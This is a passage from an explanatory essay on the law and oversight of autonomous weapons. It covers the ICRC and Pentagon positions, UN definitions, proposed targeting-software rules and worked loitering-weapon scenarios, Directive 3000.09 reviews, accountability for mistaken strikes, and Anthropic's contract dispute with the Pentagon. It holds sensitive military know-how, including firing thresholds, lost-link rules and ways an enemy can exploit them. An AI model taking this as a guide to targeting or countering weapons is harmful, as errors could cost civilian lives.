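The same reasoning affects the rule against excessive civilian harm. In Articles of War, Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks over 24 hours. It might hit a tank in an open field, where no civilians are likely to be present, or one driving through a city. The commander cannot weigh the harm from a strike without knowing which of these it will be. Sari describes three ways to deal with the problem:

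- The weapon sends what its sensors detect to a person, who makes the judgement but slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the judgement itself, which he thinks current software is too crude to do.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian property.

Breaking off the attack requires the least capable software, but it would make the weapon nearly useless in a town, where almost every street contains civilian property.

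### The Red Cross and American positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants people to make the legal judgements before launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the law applies to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and that they are responsible for whether an attack is lawful. A machine can compare measurements with a target profile, but a person has to judge whether the object is a military objective. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the person has to make that judgement by the time the weapon is activated. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon.

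At that moment, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is realistic only if the area is small, the period is short and the targets are hard to confuse with anything civilian. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. The first responds to the sonar signature and movements of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The second targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers, but fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck.

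This position has a great strength: under it, doubt is a reason to narrow the permission. A commander who cannot say what else in her square looks like a launcher has to choose a smaller square or keep the weapon on the ground. The ICRC wants a treaty that sets such limits. The treaty would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places without civilians, and would require effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapons. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

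The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, with the level depending on the weapon and the situation. The directive rests on the view, set out in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, that the rules on distinguishing civilians and limiting harm to them bind people, not weapons. On this view, compliance depends on whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was lawful given what she knew when she made it, possibly hours before a strike.

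Deveraux (2026) gives a fuller defence in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph that is not official policy. He argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission and deciding when and where to use it. In his view, if a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, that planning supplies the human judgement needed to launch, as it does for other destructive munitions. He therefore thinks debates about whether a person is "in the loop" focus too much on the last moments of a strike.

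The inquiries into past shootdowns give this argument some support. On the Vincennes, a person was in control until the end, but he was acting under pressure on false reports. A staff with a day to study traffic in the square may judge the risk to civilians better than an operator with ten seconds of video. But planners cannot see a lorry that enters the square after launch. Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that commanders cannot delegate their legal duties to machines and that some uncertainty remains after launch. He compares this to firing a long-range missile, since conditions in the target area can also change during its flight.

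The ICRC and the Pentagon therefore disagree less about timing than their public dispute suggests, since both allow a person to make the important judgements before the weapon finds a target. They disagree about how much doubt may remain at that point and whether a treaty should fix the limits. Sari disputes the ICRC's claim that people can complete the legal assessment before launch and that machines may never perform any of it. He finds nothing in the protocol that reserves every step of verification for people. In his view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low applies the presumption of civilian status, because it does not treat the doubtful object as military.

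He also argues that the ICRC's position leads to a conclusion that the ICRC rejects. If only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can assess an object that nobody has found, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful.

The ICRC has a partial answer. If a commander knows that every vessel in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship, she has in effect verified all of them and does not need to know which one the weapon will hit. That answer fails once a fishing boat enters the area. The lawfulness of the strike then depends on whether the software can tell the boat from a warship, and Sari is right that part of the verification takes place after launch. The ICRC's strict limits are meant to keep that part as small as possible.

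Sari thinks that, other things being equal, the law requires people to take part when they could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine. He would allow a machine to do all four parts only if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. His argument therefore shows that a machine may verify a target in principle, but not that any existing weapon does it well enough.

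### Why "identify" keeps moving in the UN text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts has spent much of that time discussing which functions a weapon must perform by itself to count as autonomous. Sari traces how that discussion has changed.

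| Date of text | Functions named |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage |
| 5 June 2026 | Identify, select, and engage |

The choice between "and" and "and/or" matters because the definition determines which weapons any future rules would cover. When "and" joins the functions, a weapon has to perform all of them without an operator's intervention, so each added function can exclude more weapons. A government could leave one function nominally to a human, for instance by having a soldier click "confirm" on every target the software proposes, and argue that the weapon was not autonomous. Delegations that feared this loophole preferred "and/or" or a shorter list of functions.

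Other delegations feared that the definition would be broad enough to cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. They also argued that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting. The chair removed "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that "select" already included it, then restored it in December to address these delegations' concern. The ICRC's 2015 definition also treated identification as part of selection, but in 2025 the ICRC proposed restoring "identify" and defining it separately.

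The June 2026 text does not include that definition, and delegations have used "identify" in at least five senses. Identifying the vehicle under the trees might mean noticing that something is there, recognising it as a launcher that scouts saw yesterday, or matching it to the target profile, all of which a weapon can do. It might also mean building that profile before launch, which people do, or reaching the legal conclusion that the vehicle is a military objective. The dispute between Sari and the ICRC is about that legal conclusion.

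The drafters added a clause that does more to settle which weapons count as autonomous. Under the June text, a weapon can still be autonomous if people have defined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside the definition when those planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The brigade commander's loitering weapon is therefore autonomous, because she chose only a category of target. It would have fallen outside the definition if she had sent it against one launcher at a known crossroads. The hard case is again a group that scatters, like the tanks that moved before the drones arrived. A government could read "group" broadly enough to cover all the launchers in the square.

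Sari would return to the phrase "select and engage", with "select" including identification. He argues that if a person did all the identifying or all the selecting, that person would in practice have chosen the target, and the weapon would only be carrying out the choice. This wording seems better because it directs attention to what people decided before launch and what they left to the machine.

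In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft text a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The experts adopted a weaker report in September. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference failed to agree to treaty negotiations in November. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia blocked the negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

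Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. For now, limits on these weapons depend on the existing law of war, national policy and what engineers build into the software.

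### Rules for the weapon's software

If permission and certainty are separate questions, the software should test them separately. A weapon that follows this principle attacks only when

*A* = 1 and *p* ≥ *t*,

where *A* is 1 if the commander's permission covers the object at that moment and 0 if it does not, *p* is the identification confidence and *t* is the firing threshold. The alternative is to combine everything in one score. Suppose a designer gives confidence a weight of 0.7 and being inside the square a weight of 0.3, and lets the weapon attack at 0.65. A launcher outside the square with a confidence of 0.99 scores 0.69, so the weapon attacks it without permission. A vehicle inside with a confidence of only 0.55 scores about 0.69 as well, so the weapon attacks something that is nearly as likely to be a lorry. In each case, a good answer to one question has made up for a bad answer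 to the other.

Six more specific rules follow from keeping the tests apart:

- Permission has limits of place, time and target type, which the weapon cannot widen.
- High confidence never creates permission.
- Permission never counts as evidence of identity.
- The weapon does not attack an object that it cannot identify.
- The weapon renews the identification just before impact.
- Losing the radio link has a stated effect on permission.

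Limits on place need a margin because the weapon's estimate of its position may be wrong. If the estimate could be off by 200 metres, the weapon should treat the outermost 200 metres of the square as forbidden. That reduces the commander's search area from 25 square kilometres to about 21, a loss of 15 percent. Time limits also need a margin. If a dive takes a minute, the weapon has to begin it by the 39th minute. Enemy jamming of satellite navigation could make the position error much larger, and a weapon that cannot determine its position cannot determine whether it has permission to attack.

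If confidence cannot substitute for permission, the obvious drawback is that the weapon must hold fire on a launcher just outside the square, even when the identification is certain. The commander may have drawn the boundary there only because her map ended, but she may also have drawn it because friendly troops were moving up on the other side. The camera image does not show which reason she had.

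Permission should not count as evidence either, though the reason is less obvious. The commander presumably chose the square because she expected launchers there, and that expectation does affect how likely a vehicle is to be a launcher. Suppose one vehicle in five in the square is a launcher and the rest are lorries. An image that is 50 times as likely to come from a launcher as from a lorry then gives odds of 50 to 4 that the vehicle is a launcher, or a probability of 93 percent. If she enlarges the square to take in a town, so that only one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, the same image gives odds of 50 to 49, or 51 percent. Software that gave "inside the permitted area" the same weight as before would still report 93 percent.

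Staff should therefore enter their estimate of how common launchers are as a separate piece of evidence, with its source, and revise it whenever the area changes. This adds work, and staff under pressure might enter a guess. Even then, the person approving the order could question the guess more easily if they could see it.

The rule on unidentified objects is stricter than weapons free, under which a battery may fire at unknown contacts. The rule requires software that can return "unknown", which a classifier trained only on launchers and lorries cannot do. An enemy can exploit the rule by hanging nets over launchers so that they no longer match the profile. Guns like the Phalanx do not need an exception if their profile describes an incoming missile's speed and path, because an object moving that way fits the profile even if nobody knows who made it.

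A final check just before impact uses the best view the weapon will get. Suppose 100 weapons are diving, 80 at launchers and 20 at lorries. If the check rejects 60 percent of the lorries but also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the launchers, the weapons hit 76 launchers and eight lorries. The check spares 12 lorries and four launchers, but weapons that can climb away and search again may still hit some of those launchers. The check has to come early enough for the weapon to turn aside safely, so it can never cover the last few seconds.

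A lost link is a problem because the commander can no longer withdraw or extend her permission. The rule requires only that she choose before launch how the weapon will respond. It might stop attacking at once, continue for a few minutes or continue until its time runs out. An armed drone could then fly home, land in a field or destroy itself in the air, and each option creates a different danger.

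### Earlier designs and published requirements

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early design of this kind in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor" was software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It allowed an attack only if at least one rule required it and no rule forbade it, and then looked for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site was protected.

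Arkin's governor allowed an attack only if a rule called for it, however certain the identification was. It did much less to solve the problem of identification. The simulation supplied information about what the targets were, and a governor that receives the label "fighter" for a mourner will treat the mourner as a fighter even if it applies its rules correctly.

The Pentagon's directive limits place and time by requiring weapons to complete engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. Weapons that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive's 2012 version also covered lost communications links, but only for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If the link was lost, these weapons were not allowed to select targets that no operator had chosen. The mine protocol of the UN convention is more exact. At least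 90 percent of scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. No comparable figure exists for how reliably a loitering weapon must stop when its permission ends.

Among fielded weapons, the Harpy comes closest to re-identifying its target during the attack, because it breaks off automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. An enemy crew can therefore save its radar by switching it off, but the attacker still benefits because a silent radar cannot guide missiles at aircraft. The same rule would be a greater disadvantage against rocket launchers, since a launcher that escapes by hiding under a net can fire later.

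The user of the SPICE-250 chooses whether the bomb may look for another target when it cannot find the assigned one. Allowing this changes permission to attack one object into permission to attack a category. Anyone checking the limits of that permission would therefore have to look at the settings for that mission.

### Four flights over the marked square

The commander's loitering weapon destroys itself when it attacks, so the four encounters below happen on separate flights. The commander gives the same order each time, permitting attacks on rocket launchers inside the square for 40 minutes, with a firing threshold of 0.9.

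| What the weapon finds | Does the permission cover it? | Sure enough? | What the weapon should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher inside the square, confidence 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Dive, check again and attack |
| A launcher 400 metres outside, confidence 0.98 | No | Yes | Report its position and keep searching |
| A long vehicle under a net inside the square, confidence 0.6 | Only if it is a launcher | No | Look from another angle; leave it if the doubt remains |
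| A launcher inside the square at minute 31, confidence 0.97, after a ceasefire at minute 25 | No, but the weapon has no record of the ceasefire | Yes | Depends on the rule for a lost link |

Striking the launcher may be unlawful even if it is clearly identified and inside the square. If the camera detects people walking past it, the weapon should break off the attack or request a human decision, because neither the permission nor the confidence score accounts for harm to them.

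The launcher outside the square has the highest confidence of the four, but the weapon does not attack it. If the link is working, the commander can extend the square after checking what else is there. That may take two minutes, and the launcher may have gone by then.

The weapon should next look for new evidence about the vehicle under the net. A pass from the other side might reveal a launch tube or a load of timber. If the confidence rises to 0.93, the weapon may attack. It should not attack at 0.6 merely because its battery is running low and it has found no better target.

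In the ceasefire case, the weapon lost its link at minute 20, five minutes before the order to stop. The result depends on what the commander chose before launch.

| Effect of losing the link | Permission ends at | The launcher at minute 31 | Cost if the enemy was jamming and there was no ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon stops attacking at once | Minute 20 | Survives | 20 minutes of search |
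| Permission lasts five more minutes | Minute 25 | Survives | 15 minutes of search |
| Permission lasts for the full period | Minute 40 | The weapon attacks it | None |

If the weapon attacks, it will have correctly identified a rocket launcher in the right place and within the stated time. The strike would pass a test of the software's accuracy, though it would break the ceasefire and might restart the fighting. No improvement in the camera or the classifier would prevent the strike.

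The commander can reduce the risk without any new technology. If she knows talks are under way, she can issue permission for ten minutes at a time and require a radio message to renew it. If the ceasefire has a fixed hour, she can make every permission end before it. A sudden ceasefire during jamming remains a problem, because the weapon could keep attacking for up to the full length of its last permission.

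### The military objection

Many officers would object that these rules favour the enemy. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. Its crew could park just beyond a likely boundary, cover the vehicle so that it no longer matches the profile, and jam the link to make the weapon stop attacking. Each rule gives the crew another way to survive, and a surviving launcher may fire at a crowded barracks or a city. An opponent whose weapons follow looser rules would also strike faster.

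The complaint about time is weaker than the one about lost targets. A computer can compare a position with a boundary, or the time with a deadline, in a tiny fraction of a second. Asking a person is slow, but the rules require it only when the weapon needs more permission than it has. Commanders can shorten the wait by planning for likely changes, such as by checking a neighbouring square in advance so that one message can open it. Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to release autonomous weapons at needlessly high levels. The launcher outside the square is less likely to escape if a brigade commander can extend the square herself than if the request has to reach a general.

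The drawback of a high threshold is that some real targets escape. If ten weapons attacked ten vehicles that were each 60 percent likely to be launchers, they would destroy about six launchers and four lorries. With a threshold of 0.9, they would attack none, and all six launchers would survive. A commander who thinks this is too cautious can set a lower threshold before launch, within what the law allows, after weighing the threat from the rockets against the risk to people who may be in the lorries. The rules do not allow the weapon to lower the threshold itself if it fails to find a better target.

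She can make a similar choice about jamming. Over open desert with no prospect of a ceasefire, it may be reasonable to let the weapon continue without a link for the full 40 minutes, but near a border or a town, five minutes may be too long. Sari's reading of the law leaves room for this, since it does not require a human check that would delay an attack until its military advantage was gone.

The ban on a weapon widening its own permission should have the smallest downside. Before launch, a commander can grant a larger square, a longer period or another type of target if she has the authority to do so. The ban takes effect only in situations she did not foresee or decided not to allow, such as a launcher parked across a border. Destroying that launcher might save a barracks or bring another country into the war, and the weapon's camera footage cannot show which would happen.

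## Oversight: who sets the limits, who tests them and who answers for errors

The brigade commander can draw a square and set a threshold of 0.9, but she cannot herself check that the weapon's software enforces either limit. Other people have to check that before she receives the weapon. In the United States, their instructions are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that also defines autonomous weapons.

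### The American senior review

The Department of Defense requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

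Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or mass attacks, if they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

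Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The loitering weapon that hunts rocket launchers fits none of the exemptions, so it would need both rounds of review. A supervised missile battery guarding a base could probably qualify for the second exemption, even though Patriot's software misclassified a friendly jet as a missile in 2003 in roughly that role.

The reviewers ask similar questions each time, but plans are enough in the first round and results are necessary in the second.

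| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design would let commanders and operators exercise it | The weapon, its controls and the crew's training have shown that they can |
| Failures | The design includes safeguards against unintended attacks, loss of control and tampering | Enough of those safeguards are in place |
| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have established how reliably the weapon works in such conditions |
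| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive requires testing to meet a standard that fits the harm an unintended attack could do, but gives no figure. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and procedures would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but since 2023 these measures have had to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons do.

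The newer phrase is weaker but more accurate, because no finite number of trials can rule out a failure. Suppose the loitering weapon examines 299 different lorries in trials and mistakes none of them for a launcher. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would have only a 5 percent chance of making no errors (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), so testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. They would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Both results apply only to lorries and conditions like those in the trials, and 3,000 pictures of the same ten lorries would not be enough.

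The directive leaves reviewers to decide whether 299 or 3,000 trials are enough. It also leaves open who decides what level of human judgement is "appropriate", a gap that Human Rights Watch found in both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The 2023 revision mostly made the procedure easier to follow. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to manage reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The working group helps prepare cases for the senior officials, who still make the decisions.

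In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal one. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often this happens. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now gets more information than the public. It had already asked for reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes an amendment that covers waivers and legal reviews. The directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

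The 2023 directive appears to still be in force. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published the update that President Trump ordered in June, though it may have issued an unreleased version. The White House also ordered annual reviews of the directive, its first fixed revision cycle according to CSIS, and asked for standard methods of testing military AI by early October.

In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, hoping that a host country would then restrict American access to its bases.

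The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could then no longer drop the requirement by rewriting a directive, but the phrase would be no less vague.

### Why nobody has to approve each shot

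CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. Horowitz reads the policy as allowing a commander to exercise the required judgement when she decides to use the weapon, so approving each shot is only one way to meet the standard.

A rule that required approval for each shot would defeat the purpose of a Phalanx gun's automatic mode, which is to counter attacks that arrive faster than a sailor can respond. It would also let an enemy stop a loitering weapon from attacking by jamming its radio link. And a tired operator could satisfy the rule by clicking "approve" every 20 seconds without exercising any judgment.

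In 2016 the US delegation to the United Nations said the standard of "appropriate" judgement was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Just Security lists factors including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. Flexibility is reasonable in a policy that has to cover both ship defences and drones over a town, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. Unless somebody writes down what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon before testing begins, reviewers can fit the meaning to whatever the weapon does.

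### What allied policies leave open

American allies use similar language. The Cove compares several official positions in an article on command responsibility:

| Government or group | Standard |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, in the defence ministry's AI rules, JSP 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, in its principles for responsible AI (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
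| 42 states, in a joint statement to the UN talks (2025) | "meaningful human control" |

Australia did not join the 42 states, and The Cove describes the country's position in the talks as permissive. Under NATO's principles, AI should also be reliable, and members should test it for well-defined uses throughout its life.

None of these standards specifies who sets the identification threshold or what error rate is acceptable. One British officer could approve strikes at a threshold of 0.9 and another at 0.6, and both could sincerely claim to have exercised appropriate oversight.

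No single certainty threshold would suit every operation, but a policy could require a named officer to set one for each operation, record the error rate she expects from it, and explain why that rate is acceptable. States can even agree on limits for failure rates when they want to, as they did in the UN mine protocol.

### Two records for each attack

After an attack, reviewers need to know whether the weapon had permission to engage and whether the evidence identifying the target was good enough. They need a separate record for each, because a flawless identification can lead them to overlook missing permission, and valid permission can lead them to overlook weak evidence.

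| | Permission record | Identification record |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who gave the order, and who gave them the authority | Who set the threshold, and who approved the software for use |
| Target | The types of target allowed, and any exclusions | The sensor data, the label and the score |
| Limits | The area, the start and end times, and the rule for a lost link | The model version, its settings, and the conditions in which testers measured its errors |
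| Changes | Each extension or withdrawal, with the times of sending and receipt | Each later look at the target, including the last check before impact |

The weapon destroyed the launcher at minute 31, after a ceasefire at minute 25. Its identification record would be excellent. The permission record would show that headquarters sent a withdrawal of permission at minute 25 and that the weapon never received it. If the log held only the time of sending, the weapon would appear to have disobeyed an order, and if it held only the weapon's own entries, nothing would appear wrong.

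The identification record needs more than the score. The force has to keep the images and an unchanged copy of the software so that reviewers can run the identification again. Reviewers could then try an older version or a different threshold to find out what would have prevented the attack.

Such a record is hard to keep when the weapon destroys itself. The weapon has to transmit its data before impact, and jamming may block the transmission, leaving reviewers without data from the minutes they most need to examine. Keeping a record is much easier on a ship. Admiral Fogarty could contradict the Vincennes crew's memory of a descending aircraft because the ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing.

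Permission records may also need more protection from alteration than identification records, because the people who can edit an order's stated limits after a mistaken strike may be those whose careers depend on what the limits were. Keeping a copy in an office outside the chain of command would reduce the temptation to change the record, but it would also create another secret archive that an enemy could steal.

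### Legal review and software updates

The duty to review weapons is older than military AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Lawyers traditionally ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its user can direct it at a particular target, and whether a treaty bans it.

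Lawyers can review a rifle without knowing much about where soldiers will fire it, but to review a loitering weapon they need its error rates, which depend on what else is on the roads. A careful review would therefore approve the weapon only for stated conditions, such as "armoured vehicles in open country by day". A commander who uses it in a town goes beyond what the lawyers considered, even if her own order permits the attack.

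A software update can make a weapon's earlier legal review out of date. The ICRC's guidance extends the duty to review to existing weapons that a state modifies in ways that alter their function, but it is hard to say when retraining a classifier counts as such a change. Nobody can tell from the code whether the new version confuses different things than the old one did.

Average accuracy can mislead here. The detector in the earlier example found 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flagged 2 percent of lorries. Suppose an update raises the share of launchers found to 97 percent and the share of lorries wrongly flagged to 4 percent. On roads with 100 launchers and 19,900 lorries, the new version flags 97 launchers and 796 lorries. The developer could truthfully announce that it finds more launchers, even though the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher has fallen from 19 percent to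 11 percent.

Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a weapon changes after its first operational tests, to check that the change has not damaged the weapon's safety features. A substantial change in the algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures can also send an approved weapon back to senior review. That list does not mention the firing threshold. An officer who lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 changes no code, but the weapon will attack vehicles that it ignored during the tests. It would be sensible for reviewers to approve a range of thresholds and to treat anything lower as a modification.

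Trump's June memorandum might help with unannounced updates. It directs agencies to make sure no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision is mainly meant to stop a supplier from switching off or weakening a system, but it would also let a force hold back a new version until someone has tested it.

Updates matter more when every weapon runs the same software. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre argued that identical weapons can all fail in the same way at once, whereas soldiers make different mistakes.

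A shared fault can make many errors at once much more likely, even if the average error rate is the same. Suppose 100 soldiers each encounter one lorry, and each has a separate 2 percent chance of attacking it. They will attack two lorries on average, and the chance that they attack ten or more is below one in 20,000. Now suppose 100 weapons each encounter one lorry, and all share a fault that makes them attack in a particular kind of weather, which has a 2 percent chance of occurring that day. The average is still two lorries, but there is a 2 percent chance that the weapons attack all 100.

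Scharre's argument can obscure an advantage of shared software. Engineers who find a fault can correct it in every weapon, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one at a time, and some will forget. Forces could keep much of this benefit and limit the danger of a shared fault by updating a few weapons first and comparing their identifications with those of the old version. During a war they would be tempted to skip this trial, especially if the enemy had just learned to fool the old version.

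### Who answers for a mistaken attack

Suppose the loitering weapon hits a lorry carrying timber inside the square, within the permitted 40 minutes. Different people could be responsible, depending on what the records show.

| What the records show | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that timber lorries used the road all day and left the road in the square | The commander |
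| A staff officer cut the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 because the weapon was finding too few targets | The staff officer, and any superior who agreed |
| The developer's tests showed that the model confused timber with launch tubes, and the company did not report it | The developer |
| The operator saw timber on the video in time to stop the attack, and did nothing | The operator |
| Everybody followed procedure, and the lorry was one of the errors that the tests had led them to expect | Whoever accepted that error rate, if anyone did |

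The hardest of these questions is who answers for errors. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some attacks by a weapon that learns. Its programmers could not predict everything it would learn to do, the commander did not control its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because in a just war someone must be answerable for the deaths.

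In the everyday military sense, commanders are responsible for an autonomous weapon's errors because they answer for whatever their units do. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower. It makes commanders criminally liable when they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not cover a case in which only the software made a mistake. It could cover a commander who ignores a staff officer's habit of recklessly lowering certainty thresholds.

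The commander arguably answers directly for the decision to attack, because she made it. She is at fault if she launched the weapon over a busy road without asking how often it mistook lorries for launchers. But if she asked and received a false or outdated figure, whoever supplied it is at fault. Just Security finds it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a formation of tanks would answer for an unlawful strike if the tanks scattered and the weapon then chose one of them to hit.

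Criminal law leaves gaps in accountability even when no autonomous weapon is involved. People made every important decision in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, and nobody went on trial for either. An autonomous weapon would make it more common for nobody to be tried if it spread one decision over more people, each with a smaller and more excusable part.

Suing a weapon's developer offers victims little in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air flight 655 sued both the government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that they could sue neither, because the ship had fired in combat. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran. A state can thus compensate victims even when no individual is guilty and no company is liable, but this settlement took eight years and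 did not establish who had made which mistake.

The most practical way to handle the expected error in the table's last row is to assign responsibility for it in advance. An officer would sign for the threshold and its error rate, just as the commander signs for the square. If eight of every 100 attacks at that threshold hit the wrong vehicle, she has accepted those eight errors, and an inquiry can ask whether she was right to. She would probably set the threshold more carefully with her name beside it. She may also become a scapegoat for a threshold that her superiors pressed on her, so the record should include their instructions too.

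Trump's memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in their assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. Commanders can correct mistakes quickly, but after a bad strike the same organisation that gave the permission, approved the software and set the threshold would also run the inquiry. At Minab it has also decided when the public may read the findings.

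### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought publicly over who may limit the use of an AI model. US defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

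Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he cited the "basic unpredictability" of current models and said that the company did not categorically oppose such weapons. His case against mass surveillance rested more on democratic values. The company also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its founding purpose.

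The department at first based its argument on lawful authority. At a February meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He did not claim at the meeting that Claude was unsafe. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later also argued that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

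The department was largely arguing about its legal authority, and Anthropic about the reliability of its model. Legal authority to use a weapon doesn't show that a model can tell a launcher from a lorry. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and knowing how its model fails gives Anthropic no authority over them. But the company's restriction ruled out a use altogether, which went further than warning about error rates. The department could have answered the reliability argument with test results, and Directive 3000.09 would require tests anyway before it fielded such a weapon.

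The restriction was also weaker in practice than the argument about a veto suggests, because it existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company could not see directly how the department used Claude, and it had no access to the risk scores recorded by a safeguard in the military version. The people who knew most about the model's failures would therefore not have seen the records that could reveal new ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute seems to have concerned future weapons.

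After Anthropic refused the terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts it out of defence contracts. The department also argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. This argument concerned the supplier's reliability rather than Claude's error rate, and the department conceded in court that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

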